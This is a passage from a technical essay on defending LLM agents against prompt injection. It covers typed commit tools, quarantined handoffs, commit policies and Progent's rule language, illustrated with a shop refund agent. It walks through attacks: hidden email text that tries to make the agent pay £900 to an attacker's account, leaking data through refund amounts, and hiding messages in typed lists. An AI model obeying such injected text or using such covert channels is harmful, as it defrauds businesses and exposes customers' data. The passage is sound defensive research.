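Waghmare and Sufi compared these translated hints with their own registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which they labelled with help from AI. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had hints that differed from the registry, giving a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. For 20 tools, a client that relied on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required. The registry's labels are drafts, so these differences don't show which source is right.

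The registry's labels need more checking. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi co-wrote the paper and saw the AI's suggestions, so this was not an independent test. It is still informative, because the sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable and Sufi gave that rating to only one. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might observe the change and who could reverse it, which depend on how an organisation uses the tool.

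#### Classes computed from a tool's effects

A developer can label the effects that tools are built from instead of each tool. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon for running agents that works this way. Each tool can reach the outside world only through declared effects, such as writing files or fetching from the network. Every effect has a label for how far the system can undo it, and a tool is only as reversible as its least reversible effect:

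undo(tool) = min { undo(*e*) : *e* is an effect the tool uses }

If a tool claims to be more reversible than its effects allow, the system refuses to start. People still have to label the effects, but the paper lists only about 25 main ones. For some, such as writing files, there is also a formal proof that undoing restores the earlier state, given stated assumptions about the underlying storage.

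L3M then relaxes the result. A tool runs without review if the system can undo its effects or if a person has limited its reach in advance, for example to certain websites. An agent can therefore send commits to an approved server or fetch from an approved site without review, although L3M can't undo either action. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read a secret key can still copy it into a file and send that file to an approved server. L3M calls both kinds of tool "tame", so the effects of a tame tool are not always reversible.

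#### Searching for an inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way back before each call that changes something. A person first writes down which tools undo or compensate for which others. The software then searches these relations for a sequence *π* of undoing steps and scores it by its weakest step *u*:

φ(*π*) = min { φ(*u*) : *u* in *π* }

An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation scores lower the more burdensome it is, and an irreversible step or an external side effect scores 0. The software blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence of steps to undo it or if the score is below 0.80.

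Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in three τ²-bench domains. Mean task reward, a measure of how well the agent did its job, rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. It rose for four of the six models in the airline domain but fell for five of the six in retail. The retail tools that POLAR blocked most often handle returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately ask for. A refund agent that was barred from every action without an inverse would be of little use.

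Even the airline gains may come entirely from blocking more calls, rather than from the search. In a separate test with one airline agent, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline domain has no exact inverses, so the software blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

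#### Confidence as a substitute

Developers still need to classify actions even if the agent acts only when the system is confident, because a wrong guess does more harm with some actions than with others. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of confidence-based action in a simulation of speculative execution, where software saves time by guessing the next tool call from the user's past calls and running it before the model has confirmed it. If the guess is wrong, a lookup wastes only a little work, but a bank transfer has already moved money.

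The simulated streams each contained 400 calls to 14 tools with irreversible effects and seven safe ones. When the software ran every guess, it took an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. When it ran risky guesses only above a confidence threshold, it took 40. When it waited for the model to confirm calls to any tool a developer had declared unsafe, it took none. The rule guarantees that zero, but it also delayed about 41 correct calls per stream.

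"Confidence" here means the similarity between the current request and a stored one, not the model's own certainty. The errors came from outdated guesses, not an attacker. In replays of real model outputs, wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995, so a high score did not mean a call was safe to run early. A prompt injection could cause the same problem, because an attacker can word a request to look like an ordinary one. The declared label does not depend on what the email contains.

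### The shop's tools by class

The shop has few enough tools to label by hand:

| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order(order)` | R0 | It only reads the shop's own database. |
| `cancel_order(order)` | R2 or R3 | The shop can reopen the order at a small cost, unless the customer would have to pay again. |
| `send_payment(account, amount)` | R4 | A bank may manage to recall a transfer, but the shop can't count on getting the money back from a stranger. |
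| `send_email(to, subject, body)` | R4 | The recipient keeps whatever the email disclosed. |

The lookup is correctly classed as R0, but it puts a customer's name and address into the model's input, and a later call could send them out. The class of a cancellation depends on how the customer paid, so the shop should use R3 unless its code can check the payment method.

If the shop applied the suggested policy for R4, a person would have to authorise every refund and every reply. Changing the tools could reduce the harm, even if they stayed in R4. A reply with fixed wording is still R4, but it can't contain the order records. A refund to the card that paid for the kettle is also hard to recover, since the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money. But if the tool can pay no more than the price of the order, a successful injection would lose the shop £20 instead of £900.

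## Typed commit tools

A typed commit tool performs only one kind of irreversible or outbound action, such as issuing a refund or sending a reply, and restricts the type of each argument. This leaves the model little to decide, which limits the harm the action can do. A type is the set of values an argument may take, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10 or a list of five reasons. "Commit" comes from databases, where committing a change makes it permanent. An action's commit point is the moment its effect becomes durable or visible outside the system. For a refund, this is when the payment company accepts the shop's instruction.

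Businesses restricted their employees in a similar way long before AI agents existed. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussions of computer security were about preventing disclosure, but businesses mainly need their records of money and goods to stay correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting later that year, sums up Clark and Wilson's policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

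The typed commit tool descends from the well-formed transaction, in which a user can change data only through a procedure that keeps the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters a payment rather than a new balance, and the procedure subtracts the amount from one account and adds it to another. A dishonest clerk can still enter a false payment but can't unbalance the books. Similarly, a model using a typed commit tool can decide that a refund is due, but ordinary code works out where the money goes and updates the order.

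### Valid calls and correct calls

Suppose the model proposes `refund(order="58213", amount=20.00, reason="faulty")`. Three things have to be true before the shop should want this call to take effect:

- The call parses. It names a real tool, and each argument has the expected form. An amount of "twenty or so" would fail.
- Each value is in the permitted set. The reason is on the shop's list, and the amount is no more than the customer paid. An amount of 900.00 parses but isn't permitted.
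- Each value is the right one. The kettle is in fact broken, and 58213 is the order the complaint is about.

Developers usually describe a tool's arguments in a schema, which lists each argument with its type and sometimes its limits. Model providers can then force the model's output to fit the schema through constrained decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it gives every possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*). Software works out the set *V* of tokens that could continue a valid call and rules out the rest:

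*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*s* in *V*</sub> *p*(*s*) if *t* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise.

After the model writes `reason=`, its next token must begin one of the listed reasons. The software then recomputes *V* for the token after that.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a GPT-4o model trained on complicated schemas matched them only 93% of the time in the company's own test, so OpenAI added constrained decoding, which raised this to 100%. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for the arguments of Claude's tool calls.

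Constrained decoding ensures that the output parses, and it can also restrict values to a permitted set if the provider supports the necessary limits. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a schema can set a minimum and maximum for a number, a pattern for a string and a maximum length for a list. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, supports lists of allowed values but not numerical limits, so a shop using it would have to check amounts in its own code.

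The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through, so the output may not fit the schema. OpenAI's *Function calling* adds that if a developer leaves out the strict setting, one of the company's interfaces may fall back to "best-effort" matching for schemas it can't convert. The tool's own code should therefore parse and check every call again.

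A check in code can also reveal an attack that the schema would hide. If the schema caps the amount at £20 and a prompt injection would otherwise make the model write 900, constrained decoding makes it write a permitted amount instead. The tool receives an ordinary-looking call, and the shop never learns of the attack. With a looser schema, a strict check in code would reject the 900 and leave a record of the attempt.

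Neither method can verify that a permitted value is correct. OpenAI warns that a model may still make mistakes in the values of a valid output. For the shop, an attacker's false complaint can lead to the same tool call as an honest one.

### Redesigning the refund tool

The developer can narrow the shop's `send_payment(account, amount)` in four steps:

1. Tie the payment to an order. The tool becomes `refund(order, account, amount, reason)`, with a list of five reasons: faulty, late, wrong item, not as described, and unwanted. Code can now look up the price and refuse to pay back more than the customer paid.
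2. Drop the account. The shop's records show which card paid for the order, so code sends the money back to that card. The tool is now `refund(order, amount, reason)`, and an attacker's account number has nowhere to go.
3. Replace the order number with a handle. When an email arrives, the server opens a ticket, finds the sender's orders and gives each one a short name, such as `order_1`. The tool accepts only the names issued for this ticket, and code translates them back into order numbers.
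4. Replace the amount with a choice of `full`, `half` or `shipping`. Code works out the sum.

OpenAI recommends something similar in its guide, though as general advice on designing functions, not as a defence against attack. It tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the code has the order number, for example, OpenAI suggests a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters. An injection then can't change those arguments, because the model doesn't supply them.

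Handles don't need to be secret, because `order_1` means nothing outside its ticket. They also make it practical to list every allowed value in a schema. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values in a schema, so a shop with 10,000 orders couldn't list them all, but it could list the two or three that belong to one customer.

The server must choose those orders without relying on the text of the email, since an attacker can write any order number there. It could use the account the customer was logged in to, or the sender's address if the mail system has verified it. If an attacker still impersonated another customer, the refund would go to that customer's card.

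*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write programs. In its example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may include only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds a record to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create one. If the agent invents a record, it can't give the record that type, so the type checker rejects the program before it runs. File access works the same way, since a program needs a path token to open a file. It can narrow a token to a subfolder but can't make one for a folder outside that folder. The shop's handles enforce their limits with a lookup when the tool is called instead of a type checker.

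The developer also has to replace `send_email(to, subject, body)` with `send_reply(order, template)`. The model picks one of, say, twelve templates that an employee has written. Code takes the recipient from the order and fills in the order number and the refund from the shop's records. If a template had a blank for the model to complete in its own words, the body would again contain free text.

Suppose the model treats everything in the kettle email's hidden notice as true. It still can't request £900, because no argument accepts a sum, and it can't name the new account or the auditor's address. The worst refund it can propose is `refund(order="order_1", amount="full", reason="faulty")`, which pays £20 to the card used to buy the kettle.

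This works only if the shop removes the old tools. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent with an unrestricted code interpreter can bypass the safe function for adding records and write to the file directly. If the shop's agent kept `send_payment` for unusual cases, an attacker could get the agent to use it by describing an unusual case.

### Counting what an attacker can still choose

The shop also sells abroad. Suppose a customer in Dublin has bought a coffee grinder for €60.00, including shipping. If the refund tool accepts an exact amount, the model can choose any sum from €0.01 to €60.00, which gives 6,000 amounts. With five reasons, one handle allows

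6,000 × 5 = 30,000 calls.

All 30,000 possible calls send money to the same card, and none costs the shop more than €60. If the tool offers only `full`, `half` and `shipping`, there are 3 × 5 = 15 calls. The largest possible loss is still €60, but an employee can read through every possible call, and the refund can reveal less.

A refund can reveal information because the customer sees the amount. Suppose the agent can look up other people's orders, and a hidden instruction tells it to refund the last three digits of another customer's phone number in cents. The attacker receives €4.71 and learns that the number ends in 471. A choice among *n* values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question:

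| Refund tool | Possible calls | Most the amount can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amount | 30,000 | log<sub>2</sub> 6,000 ≈ 12.6 bits |
| Full, half or shipping | 15 | log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits |

With the three choices, an attacker could still learn whether another customer lives in London, but not a phone number. If the confirmation email states the reason for the refund, the reason adds log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.3 bits in either case.

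These figures are for a single call. If the tool allowed repeated partial refunds of exact amounts, the attacker could combine them to send more data. There are C(6,000, 10) ordered sequences of ten refunds that total no more than €60.00, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. That is about 104 bits, enough for a postcode and a house number. A handle that stops working after one refund would prevent this.

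By the same arithmetic, choosing one of the email tool's twelve templates conveys at most 3.6 bits. A free-text message of 200 keyboard characters can convey up to 1,314 bits, and most real emails are longer.

The count also shows why handles are useful in read tools. If `look_up_order` accepts only this ticket's handles, the model never sees another customer's phone number, so there is much less private data that the amount could reveal.

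### Types between two models

Types can also restrict what reaches the model that chooses the actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the dual LLM pattern, in which the privileged model has the tools but never receives what the quarantined model extracts from the untrusted text. The privileged model can have an email summarized and shown to the user, but it can't make a decision that depends on the email's contents.

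In their version, the quarantined agent may pass information across if it belongs to one of four types:

- Integers: they argue that an instruction needs some free text, which a number doesn't contain.
- Floating-point numbers, meaning numbers with a fractional part: these cover more values but are still only numbers.
- Booleans: the value is either true or false.
- Enums, or multiple choice: the value is text, but the developer has written and vetted every option in advance.

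The quarantined agent can combine several values in an object or a short list, which the paper calls a handoff. The provider's constrained decoding makes the handoff match its schema. The privileged agent receives free text only as an opaque variable, which it can place somewhere but can't read.

Jacob and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In each, they compared an ordinary agent with one that used typed handoffs:

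| Task | Model | Utility, ordinary → typed | Attack success rate, ordinary → typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy products that matched 500 written requests in WebShop, a simulated store. The attacker added text to one review of the right product, claiming that the product was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page. In the typed version, the quarantined agent scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews. Utility was low for both agents because many of the requests were hard even without an attack.

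In the scheduling task, an agent arranged a meeting by email for a user whose calendar contained private notes. The other person's emails asked for the whole calendar, and the ordinary agent leaked private notes in 63 of 100 conversations. The typed version turned the emails into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed set. A separate model wrote the reply from the proposed times, without reading the emails.

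Bug fixing was the hardest task to fit into types. Jacob and colleagues used 180 reports of real bugs and added a request to create an unrelated file. The ordinary agent nearly always complied. In the typed version, the quarantined agent read the report and passed on the kind of bug, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planner wrote three plans from this handoff. A judge model, which could read the original report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then worked from that plan and the handoff.

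The typed agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than the ordinary one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to losing the reports' natural language, which often explains what is wrong. They also had to test considerably to find a handoff that worked.

The measured attack success rates of zero are weak evidence alone, because each task used one fixed attack text and counted only one kind of harm. Jacob and colleagues rely mainly on the design argument and ran the attacks to confirm it. The experiments are more informative about task performance, which did not measurably fall for simple decisions but fell a great deal on a task that depended on detailed explanations.

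### Types on the way in and on the way out

A typed handoff and a typed commit tool both use restricted values, but they sit on opposite sides of the model that chooses the action. In the notation used for action selectors, an ordinary agent's action depends on trusted text *T* and untrusted text *U*. With a typed handoff *h*(*U*), the choice becomes

*A* = π(*T*, *h*(*U*)), with *h*(*U*) in a fixed set *H*.

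The attacker can affect the choice only by changing which member of *H* arrives. If the handoff is one of five reasons, the attacker can send the privileged model only five different messages. This does not restrict *A*, so a model with a general payment tool could still misread an order record and pay the wrong account.

A typed commit tool restricts the model's output but not its input, so the action *A* is always in a fixed set *C* of calls. Even if the model reads an entire hostile email and is misled by it, the code accepts only calls in *C*. The same limit applies when the model makes a mistake that no attacker caused.

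A typed commit tool depends on the code that checks and executes the call. A typed handoff also depends on the privileged model not interpreting the numbers and options it receives as instructions.

A developer can combine typed commit tools with a quarantined agent, but the extra benefit varies. It is small for the shop because, although the hidden notice would no longer reach the privileged model, the attacker could still lie about the kettle and get the same £20. The shop would also have to run two agents for every email, an overhead that Jacob and colleagues acknowledge.

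The bug-fixing agent, by contrast, needs to run shell commands and rewrite code, so no short list of permitted calls would let it do its job. It is more practical to restrict what the agent reads than what it does.

### False values and hidden messages

A typed value can be false. Jacob and colleagues' definition of prompt injection excludes attacks that mislead the model with false information, which they list as a limitation of their method. The exclusion is reasonable for their purpose, since an agent that acts on a false bug report is still trying to fix bugs, but the deception may still harm the victim. For example, an attacker could report a fault in a login check that works correctly, and the quarantined agent could pass on the right file and line numbers with the category "improper permissions". The privileged agent might then weaken the check while trying to repair it, even though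 it received no instruction from the attacker.

Sometimes the developer can limit the effect of one false value by combining it with others. The shopping agent uses the median review score, so a single hostile review can shift the result only a little when there are many honest ones. But an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews controls the median. The shop can't use a median because it has only one customer's account of what happened to the kettle. It needs rules on the values instead, such as a limit on refunds per customer, and some record of where each value came from.

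Typed values can also hide text. Any message can be written as a sequence of numbers, and an integer with no upper limit can encode one of any length. Jacob and colleagues restrict lists to "some small upper bound" to prevent such decoding attacks, but they don't test how long a list can safely be. A list of *L* items, each with *k* options, carries up to

*L* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits.

The calendar has seven days with nine one-hour slots each, or 63 slots, so each suggested time can carry nearly 6 bits. That is more than enough to give every letter its own slot, and a list of 100 suggested times could therefore spell out a 100-letter instruction.

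For such an attack to work, the quarantined agent would have to encode a message in the list, and the privileged agent would have to decode and obey it. This is much harder than putting a sentence in an email, but it isn't absurd. In the attack on Grok described earlier, the assistant decrypted the attacker's instructions itself. A cap on each list may not be enough if the agents exchange a new list after every email, because the attacker could spread a message over several lists.

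Ordinary code can reduce how much information the list can carry without shortening it. If the code removes duplicates and sorts the slots by time, their order carries no information. Each of the 63 slots is then either present or absent, so the list carries at most 63 bits, or about ten letters. A legitimate list of suggested times loses nothing unless its order showed which times the sender preferred. Integers need limits too. A review score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits.

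### Tasks that need free text

Some tasks can't be reduced to a choice from a list. A customer may ask whether the kettle works with American sockets, which none of the twelve templates covers. The shop could add a template for every such question, but the list would grow long, and models find it harder to choose among many tools than among a few. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Making all the templates options of a single tool keeps the number of tools down, but somebody still has to write and review each template.

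Zhou and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. In their bibliography example, the developer could prevent invented records with a single tool that fetches a record and writes it to the file. But the agent could not then sort or filter the records with code and would have to inspect them one by one. Their system lets the agent write any code that has no outside effects and applies the types only where the program interacts with the outside world. They report that the system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, which also has a model write programs.

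The shop could use the same division. Its model could reason in free text, compare the order with the returns policy, and write notes for itself, since none of this leaves the system. Only the tools that issue the refund and send the reply need narrow arguments.

Opaque variables help when text has to reach a person but the privileged model doesn't need to read it. In the calendar study, the meeting's description goes from the email to the calendar this way. But the attacker still controls the text. Another agent that later reads the calendar will read any instructions in the description, and the types don't protect a user who clicks a link in it.

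When a reply must be original, as with the question about sockets, the developer has to accept a free-text argument and restrict the others. `send_answer(order, text)` could still send only to the customer who asked, and the agent could access only that customer's records. A prompt injection could then make the model send the customer nonsense or a false promise, but the model would have no other customer's address to put in the message. For questions that no template covers, the shop could also give the agent a tool that takes only the handle and passes the ticket to an employee.

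## Commit policies

The shop's typed refund tool accepts the same calls regardless of which calls came before. If the model proposes `refund(order="order_1", amount="full", reason="faulty")` twice, both calls have the right types, although the shop owes the customer only one refund. To refuse the second call, the shop's code has to take the first into account.

A commit policy is a set of rules by which ordinary code decides whether a proposed call may take effect now. As a function, it is

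*D*(tool, arguments, state) = allow, ask or deny.

The state consists of the shop's own records, such as what the customer paid and which refunds have already gone out. If the answer is `ask`, the software holds the call until a person decides. Types define a fixed set *C* of calls, and the policy selects the part of *C* that is open in state *s*:

*C*<sub>*s*</sub> = { *c* in *C* : *D*(*c*, *s*) = allow }.

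This set can differ between two customers, or between morning and afternoon for the same customer. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe software for running agents in which the work is divided the same way, with the model proposing an action and the host application authorising it. They claim no formal guarantee, since the host still needs secure tools and careful rules.

### Denial as the default

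The code refuses any call that no rule permits, which is called default denial. Suppose a developer gives the agent a tool for issuing gift cards but forgets to write a rule for it. The tool won't work until somebody writes one, whereas if the code allowed everything by default, the agent could give away gift cards until somebody noticed.

The default also has to cover missing information. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. It distinguishes a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. If the shop's refund records are unavailable, the prohibition "no refund if the order already has one" lets the call through, because the code can't confirm an earlier refund. The precondition "a refund only if the records show no earlier one" blocks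 the call.

A language model could judge each call instead, but it may make mistakes about things that code can compute. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 160 calls from simulated customer service against the written policies. It disagreed with their rule-checking code on 77 calls, and the records showed that the model was wrong on 30 of those. Four times, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes.

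### The refund agent's rules

The shop's manager wants four limits. A refund takes effect only if:

1. the records show no earlier refund for the order;
2. the amount is no more than the customer paid;
3. the day's refunds, including this one, come to no more than €1,000;
4. the amount is no more than €80, or an employee has approved it.

The code converts refunds in pounds to euros before it applies the limits. Let *x* be the amount, *p* what the customer paid, *r* the number of earlier refunds for the order, and *d* the day's total so far. Then

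- *D* = deny if *r* > 0, *x* > *p* or *d* + *x* > 1,000, or if any of these values is missing;
- *D* = ask if none of that applies and *x* > 80;
- *D* = allow otherwise.

An employee can therefore approve a large refund but not a second one. The tool's code already calculates the amount, but the limit catches mistakes in that code, such as using the list price for a customer who paid with a discount.

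Suppose the customer in Dublin writes that the €60 coffee grinder doesn't work.

1. The model proposes `refund(order="order_1", amount="full", reason="faulty")`.
2. The tool's code checks the types, translates `order_1` into an order number and works out the amount, €60.
3. The policy code looks up the state: no earlier refund, €60 paid, €410 refunded today.
4. It applies the rules. The amount is no more than the customer paid, 410 + 60 = 470 is below 1,000, and 60 is below 80, so the answer is `allow`.
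5. The code records the refund and instructs the payment company.

An hour later, a second email arrives from the same customer, with hidden text claiming that the payment failed and must go out again. In response, the model proposes the same call as before. A handle that expired after one refund would not prevent this, because the second email has opened a new ticket with a new `order_1`. But the code relies on the shop's records rather than the email. The records show the earlier refund, so the code denies the call and returns the reason to the model. The system built by Yu and colleagues likewise never accepts the agent's own claims as facts.

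Timing can undermine these rules. If the agent handles two emails about the grinder at once, both checks could pass before either refund is recorded. The code therefore has to check the limits and reserve the money in one indivisible database operation. *Conflux* (2026), which presents a system for stopping agents from exceeding their authority, lists the gap between the last check and the action taking effect as an open engineering task.

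The daily limit can also delay refunds to honest customers. Once the agent has refunded €1,000 in a day, the code refuses their requests until the next day, unless an employee refunds them by hand.

### Choosing the tools in advance

AgentDojo's 2024 release included an early policy for agents called the tool filter, which limits the tools an agent can use but sets no rules about their arguments. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a language model looks at the user's request and lists the tools the task needs, and the software removes the rest. If the user only wants a summary of today's appointments, the agent loses its email tool, so an injection in a calendar entry can't make it send an email.

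The filter doesn't help when the task and the attack need the same tools. In the travel environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built, one user asks for a room in the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and one attacker wants a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris. The agent needs the booking tool for the user's task, and the filter doesn't limit which hotel the agent books.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how often this happens in AgentDojo. They allowed each task exactly the tools it requires, with any arguments, and counted the attacks whose necessary calls were all allowed. They found 99 out of 609, or about 16%. A real filter may do worse, since a model has to guess which tools the task requires. Such a filter would barely protect the shop's agent, because any email may call for a refund, a reply or a cancellation.

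### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Progent, a system that its developers first described in April 2025 and have since revised, adds rules about arguments. Each rule has the form

*effect* *tool* when { *conditions* }, fallback *action*.

The effect is `allow` or `forbid`. Conditions can compare an argument with a constant, look for it in a list, match it against a text pattern or check its length, and they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback sets what happens to a refused call: the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the model can try something else. If the shop's refund tool took an exact amount, its limit for approval could be the rule

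`forbid refund when { amount > 80 }, fallback request user inspection`.

For each call, code checks the tool's `forbid` rules before its `allow` rules and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it refuses the call.

The conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call. The shop couldn't write its daily limit as a condition, because the language can't express the sum of earlier refunds. To enforce the limit, software would have to rewrite the rule after every refund.

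Progent's main addition is that a language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent works:

1. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy *P*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Code checks each proposed call against the current policy.
3. After each call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update. It sees the call but not the result, so an injection in the result can't affect this decision.
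4. If an update may be needed, the model drafts a new policy *P*′, this time with the result in view.
5. A solver compares *P*′ with the current policy *P*. If *P*′ permits no call that *P* refuses, the update is a narrowing and the software applies it. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the agenda to whoever is organising Friday's meeting. The initial policy has to leave the recipient unspecified, but once the agent has read the calendar, the model can narrow the policy to the organiser's address.

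The comparison is a problem in logic. Let Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) mean that the argument values *v* satisfy no `forbid` rule in *P* and at least one `allow` rule. Then *P*′ narrows *P* if, for every tool,

for all *v*: Φ<sub>*P*′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*).

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether formulas about numbers, text and lists can be satisfied, to check whether a policy update expands what the agent may do. In effect, the solver searches for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one refuses. If the model lowers a refund limit from €80 to €60, no such call exists. If it raises the limit to €100, a refund of €90 is one example. An update that tightens ten rules and adds one new tool also counts as an expansion.

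Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that *P* permits. Between approved expansions, the solver's check guarantees

*A*(*P*<sub>0</sub>) ⊇ *A*(*P*<sub>1</sub>) ⊇ *A*(*P*<sub>2</sub>) ⊇ …

Progent calls this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an injection takes over the model that drafts the updates, because the comparison depends only on the two policies.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof takes a few lines, and its practical value depends on several assumptions:

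- The user's request is honest. An attacker may control everything the agent reads afterwards, but not the request, the model or the developer's instructions.
- The initial policy is tight enough. If it lets the agent email anyone, every later policy may do so too.
- The approver makes no mistakes. After a bad approval, the permitted set shrinks again only from its new, larger size.
- Every call passes through the check. When Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, it can't control tools that are built into the agent.

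Narrowing a policy can also help an attacker. In the agenda example, a malicious calendar entry might cause the model to restrict the recipient to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this because the old policy already permitted that address. The attacker gains no new permission, but the agent can no longer email the real organiser.

People can add fixed rules that take priority over the model's policy, so a call that a fixed rule forbids stays forbidden whatever the model writes. Progent also states that the combined policy never permits more than the fixed rules do. That doesn't follow from its algorithm, which passes any call the fixed rules don't mention to the model's policy. An administrator who wants to rule out a call has to forbid it explicitly in a fixed rule.

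The first assumption is a problem for the shop because the only request it can trust is its own standing instruction to handle each email according to the returns policy. A policy based on that instruction has to permit refunds, replies and cancellations, so it would add little to the manager's four rules. A model could write a much more restrictive policy from the customer's email, but an attacker may have written that email.

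### Progent's results

Progent's evaluation used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. The software approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Besides AgentDojo, the evaluation used ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
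| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Utility on AgentDojo fell from 79.4% to 76.3% and stayed about the same on ASB. The tool filter lost more utility on AgentDojo and let more attacks through. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The developers left out two of AgentDojo's attacker goals, which steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because Progent isn't meant to stop such attacks.

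They also compared ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Handling of updates | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No updates, so the initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Software applies narrowings and refuses expansions | below 1.0% |
| Software approves all updates | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests. The 0% figure depends on the reviewer never permitting payments to arbitrary recipients, and many users would be less careful.

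Monotonic confinement contributed little to the main result, because the set of permitted calls can grow at any time when the software approves every expansion. The fall to 1.0% is mostly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies for these tasks, and most of the fall came from the policy it wrote before reading any untrusted data. Injected instructions to permit the attacker's tools raised the rate only slightly, even though the software would have approved the change.

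Outside tests have been less favourable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found the large utility losses described earlier. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open 2026 model, gemma-4-26B, as both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but utility without an attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Progent competes with their own system, and with only 16 tasks the true utility loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points.

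Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks came from two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay a bill in a file. The other four came from requests for a refund to someone in the transaction history. None of these requests names an account, so a policy written from the request can't restrict the payment to the right account.

Sharma and colleagues tested Progent's policies without running attacks. They built 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's legitimate tasks and labelled each according to whether the task needs it. They then gave each unneeded call a weight from 1, for a harmless read, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or a third party. A policy's leakage is

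(weight of the unneeded calls it permits) / (weight of all unneeded calls).

When Anthropic's Sonnet-5 wrote the policies, Progent leaked 10.3%, compared with 35.5% for a list of exactly the right tools. Progent's policies permitted 90.2% of the calls that an average task requires and left 34 of the 609 attacks open. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200 after reading the landlord's notice, and the policy permitted amounts of 0 and 0.01 as well as 1,200.

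When Sharma and colleagues switched the updates off, leakage rose to 16.1% but the share of required calls did not increase. The updates therefore removed permissions that the tasks didn't need. In full runs without attacks, the agent completed 87.6% of tasks both with and without Progent. With the smaller Haiku-4.5 as the policy writer, the completion rate was 5.2 percentage points lower, so the larger loss with gemma may reflect a weaker policy writer. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels behind the leakage figures, and the rest rely on the researchers' judgement.

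### Who should write the rules

Developers know what each tool can do, but their rules have to suit everyone who installs the software. The developer of a general shop agent can require that a refund go to the original card, but wouldn't know that this shop wants approval above €80. Even careful rules written by people have gaps. Yu and colleagues wrote a reference set of rules by hand to measure violations in simulated retail conversations, but it missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card until an audit found the error. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check on tools, notes that deterministic rules can be wrong or incomplete.

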